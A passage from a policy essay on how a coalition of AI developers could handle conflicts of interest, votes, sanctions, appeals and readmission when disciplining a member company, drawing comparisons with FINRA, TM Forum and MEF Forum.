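The consortia deal only partly with conflicts of interest. TM Forum's trustees may not discuss or vote on a matter in which they have a conflict, but its bylaws do not specify whether competing with the accused company counts as a conflict. The committee that reviews expulsions is meant to draw most of its members from independents and from companies that mainly provide communications or media services, to avoid conflicts between rival suppliers. A coalition of AI developers could not easily copy this unless it admitted customers such as hospitals and banks.

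Independent directors are a more practical choice. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors cannot win a vote alone. Thomas wants an independent majority for AI too. To find people whom both sides respect, he would seat an independent governor only if most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independents approved. The industry governors could also use this requirement to reject anyone they expected to be strict, including critics of the industry.

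An independent majority can weaken over time. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a FINRA-style standards body that would test companies' models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no position itself, Nguyen and her colleagues warned of "composition drift" at such a body, in which public representatives acquire new conflicts of interest and lose sight of public priorities. Their article avoids relying on an independent majority.

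They proposed to separate the work instead:

- Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations.
- Companies would commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.
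- Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

The multi-year commitment matters most for discipline, because a company under investigation could otherwise threaten to stop paying or to shut the evaluators out. The proposal does not specify who would rule on a disputed breach. Outside evaluators can establish what happened, but an auditor that also chose the penalty would be judging its own findings. If the accused company paid the auditor directly, the auditor would also have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

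Other critics want the government to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that public authorities must have the final power to set and enforce standards, and that penalties must not depend on political whims. A regulator could compel evidence and fine a company that had left every coalition. Unlike a private coalition, it would be bound by the First Amendment, which restricts how the US government may punish speech.

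Political whims are a danger, though. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He also notes that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that informal negotiations later ended the restriction. A company would have little protection for its opinions without a published charge or hearing.

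Two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published a broader criticism, *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins objected that AI companies were raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She called for public power and democratic oversight that included workers and civil society. Her criticism applies to any internal procedure, because the accused company and its fellow members may agree on a quiet settlement that suits them while the people a model could harm have no say. Letting outsiders complain and publishing the outcome would help, but the public would still have no vote.

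Until a law creates a regulator, the best available arrangement is to have outside investigators find the facts and a panel with an independent majority decide. The other members could give evidence, but none of them should vote on removing a rival.

### Counting the votes

Coalitions may still leave the decision to their members. In a coalition of six, excluding the accused company leaves five voters. If removal requires a two-thirds majority, four of them must vote for it, so two allies of the company can block it. A simple majority requires only three votes, so the same two allies could not prevent removal.

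The two-thirds rule prevents a narrow majority from expelling a critic, but it doesn't help a dissenter who has no allies. It also gives the same protection to a careless company with two allies.

Commercial ties make such alliances likely. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, and Nvidia sells chips to its fellow signatories of the White House Accord. If one of the two allies had to step aside because it owned shares in the accused company, four voters would remain. Three votes would be enough to remove the member, and the other ally could no longer block the removal. Because a ruling on who may vote can decide the case, someone outside the coalition should make that ruling before the hearing.

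The number of votes needed also depends on whether the two-thirds is a share of the whole board or only of those taking part. On a board of 12, TM Forum's rule would require eight votes however many trustees attended. The prpl Foundation counts only the directors taking part, and seven would make a quorum, so five votes could expel a member. TM Forum makes an exception for breaking "any applicable law", which lets a simple majority of those present expel a member. That could mean four votes on a board of 12. The clause does not require a court to have found that the company broke the law, so an AI coalition that copied it could expel a company over an unproven allegation in a lawsuit.

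### Sanctions short of expulsion

Publishing its findings is the mildest public sanction a coalition can impose. Customers and regulators can then draw their own conclusions. The coalition should publish the company's reply alongside the findings. Some details would help attackers, so the coalition may have to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three tiers of disclosure, in which the public sees ratings, the developer receives detailed findings, and the government receives classified information about dangerous capabilities.

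Required audits reduce the danger more than expulsion does, because an auditor can notice the next failure. They should usually come before any loss of membership. A coalition could also use audits to harass a critic, so the coalition should state in each order what the auditor will examine and when the audits will end.

Taking away a company's vote is appropriate if the company has misused it, for instance by packing a committee or hiding a conflict of interest. It is a poor response to unsafe conduct because it leaves the company's models unchanged. It also removes a dissenter's influence without the publicity of an expulsion. A company that loses its vote should still be able to attend meetings and put its objections on the record.

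Suspension rules need more careful drafting than the consortia give them. MEF Forum bars suspended members from all its activities. If an AI coalition adopted that rule, it would cut a suspended company off from the exchange of safety information. The coalition should instead withdraw the company's vote, committee seats and right to advertise its membership, but continue to exchange safety information with it. If the company had leaked confidential reports, the other members could send it only what it needed to fix a flaw, without saying who had found the flaw.

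A scale of sanctions is useless if nobody applies it. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labelled none in the first year, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). A consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 qualified, based on public records of complaints, regulatory actions and ties to expelled firms.

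FINRA has since moved further towards informal repair. According to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*, it has expanded a programme that resolves systemic problems without a formal review and now examines certain firms every six years instead of every four. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, said it cared more about the "right outcome" than "case numbers, fine amounts". Informal repair suits an honest first mistake, but the coalition still needs to record the mistake so that people can recognise a repeat. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing that March generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but thought the SEC should supervise it more closely.

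Thomas's plan also starts with remediation. The AI body would handle lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and its government supervisor would impose large fines or withdraw a released model. He does not propose expulsion, which would make little sense under a law that binds every frontier developer.

### Reasons, appeal and readmission

Publishing the reasons for an expulsion makes it harder to remove a member on a pretext. The published decision should identify the act, the rule it broke and the evidence, report how the vote split, and explain any difference from the penalty in similar earlier cases. If a coalition expelled a critic for hiding an incident after only warning another member for the same conduct, readers could ask it to justify the difference.

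An appeal can catch mistakes or bias in the original panel, but the courts are unlikely to provide a full one. In "The Internal Affairs of Associations Not for Profit" (1930), Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee wrote that judges would generally overturn an expulsion only if the procedure was unfair, the association had broken its own rules, or it had acted in bad faith. Judges held back because they might get lost in unfamiliar material such as a church's doctrine or a lodge's rules (the "dismal swamp"), because a ruling would only inflame some quarrels (the "hot potato"), and because outside interference might stunt an association (the "living tree").

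Chafee recognised that some associations had a "stranglehold" on their members, as a union did when workers had to belong to it to get a job. The case for a court to step in grows stronger with that power.

Of the reasons courts hesitate to review expulsions, the most relevant for AI is the difficulty of judging technical questions. A judge can easily check whether a company received 30 days' notice but would struggle to decide whether its safeguards were adequate. A coalition should therefore provide its own appeal on the facts, to an arbitrator or a second panel whose members took no part in the first decision. The removal procedures of TM Forum and MEF Forum do not include such an appeal, and the board's decision is final.

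An appeal must also be decided before the expulsion takes effect. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion could have put the firm out of business before it could win its appeal. An AI coalition could suspend a company but keep auditing it until its appeal is decided.

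Readmission ends a penalty that is no longer needed, and the prospect of it gives an expelled company a reason to fix its faults. TM Forum leaves the decision to its board. MEF Forum lets a majority remove a company but requires two-thirds of its entire board to readmit it, so a little over a third of the directors can keep the company out permanently. A fairer rule would set the conditions for readmission on the day of the expulsion, such as fixing the fault and passing two audits six months apart. Once an independent auditor confirmed that the company had met them, it would return without another vote and without having to retract its opinions.
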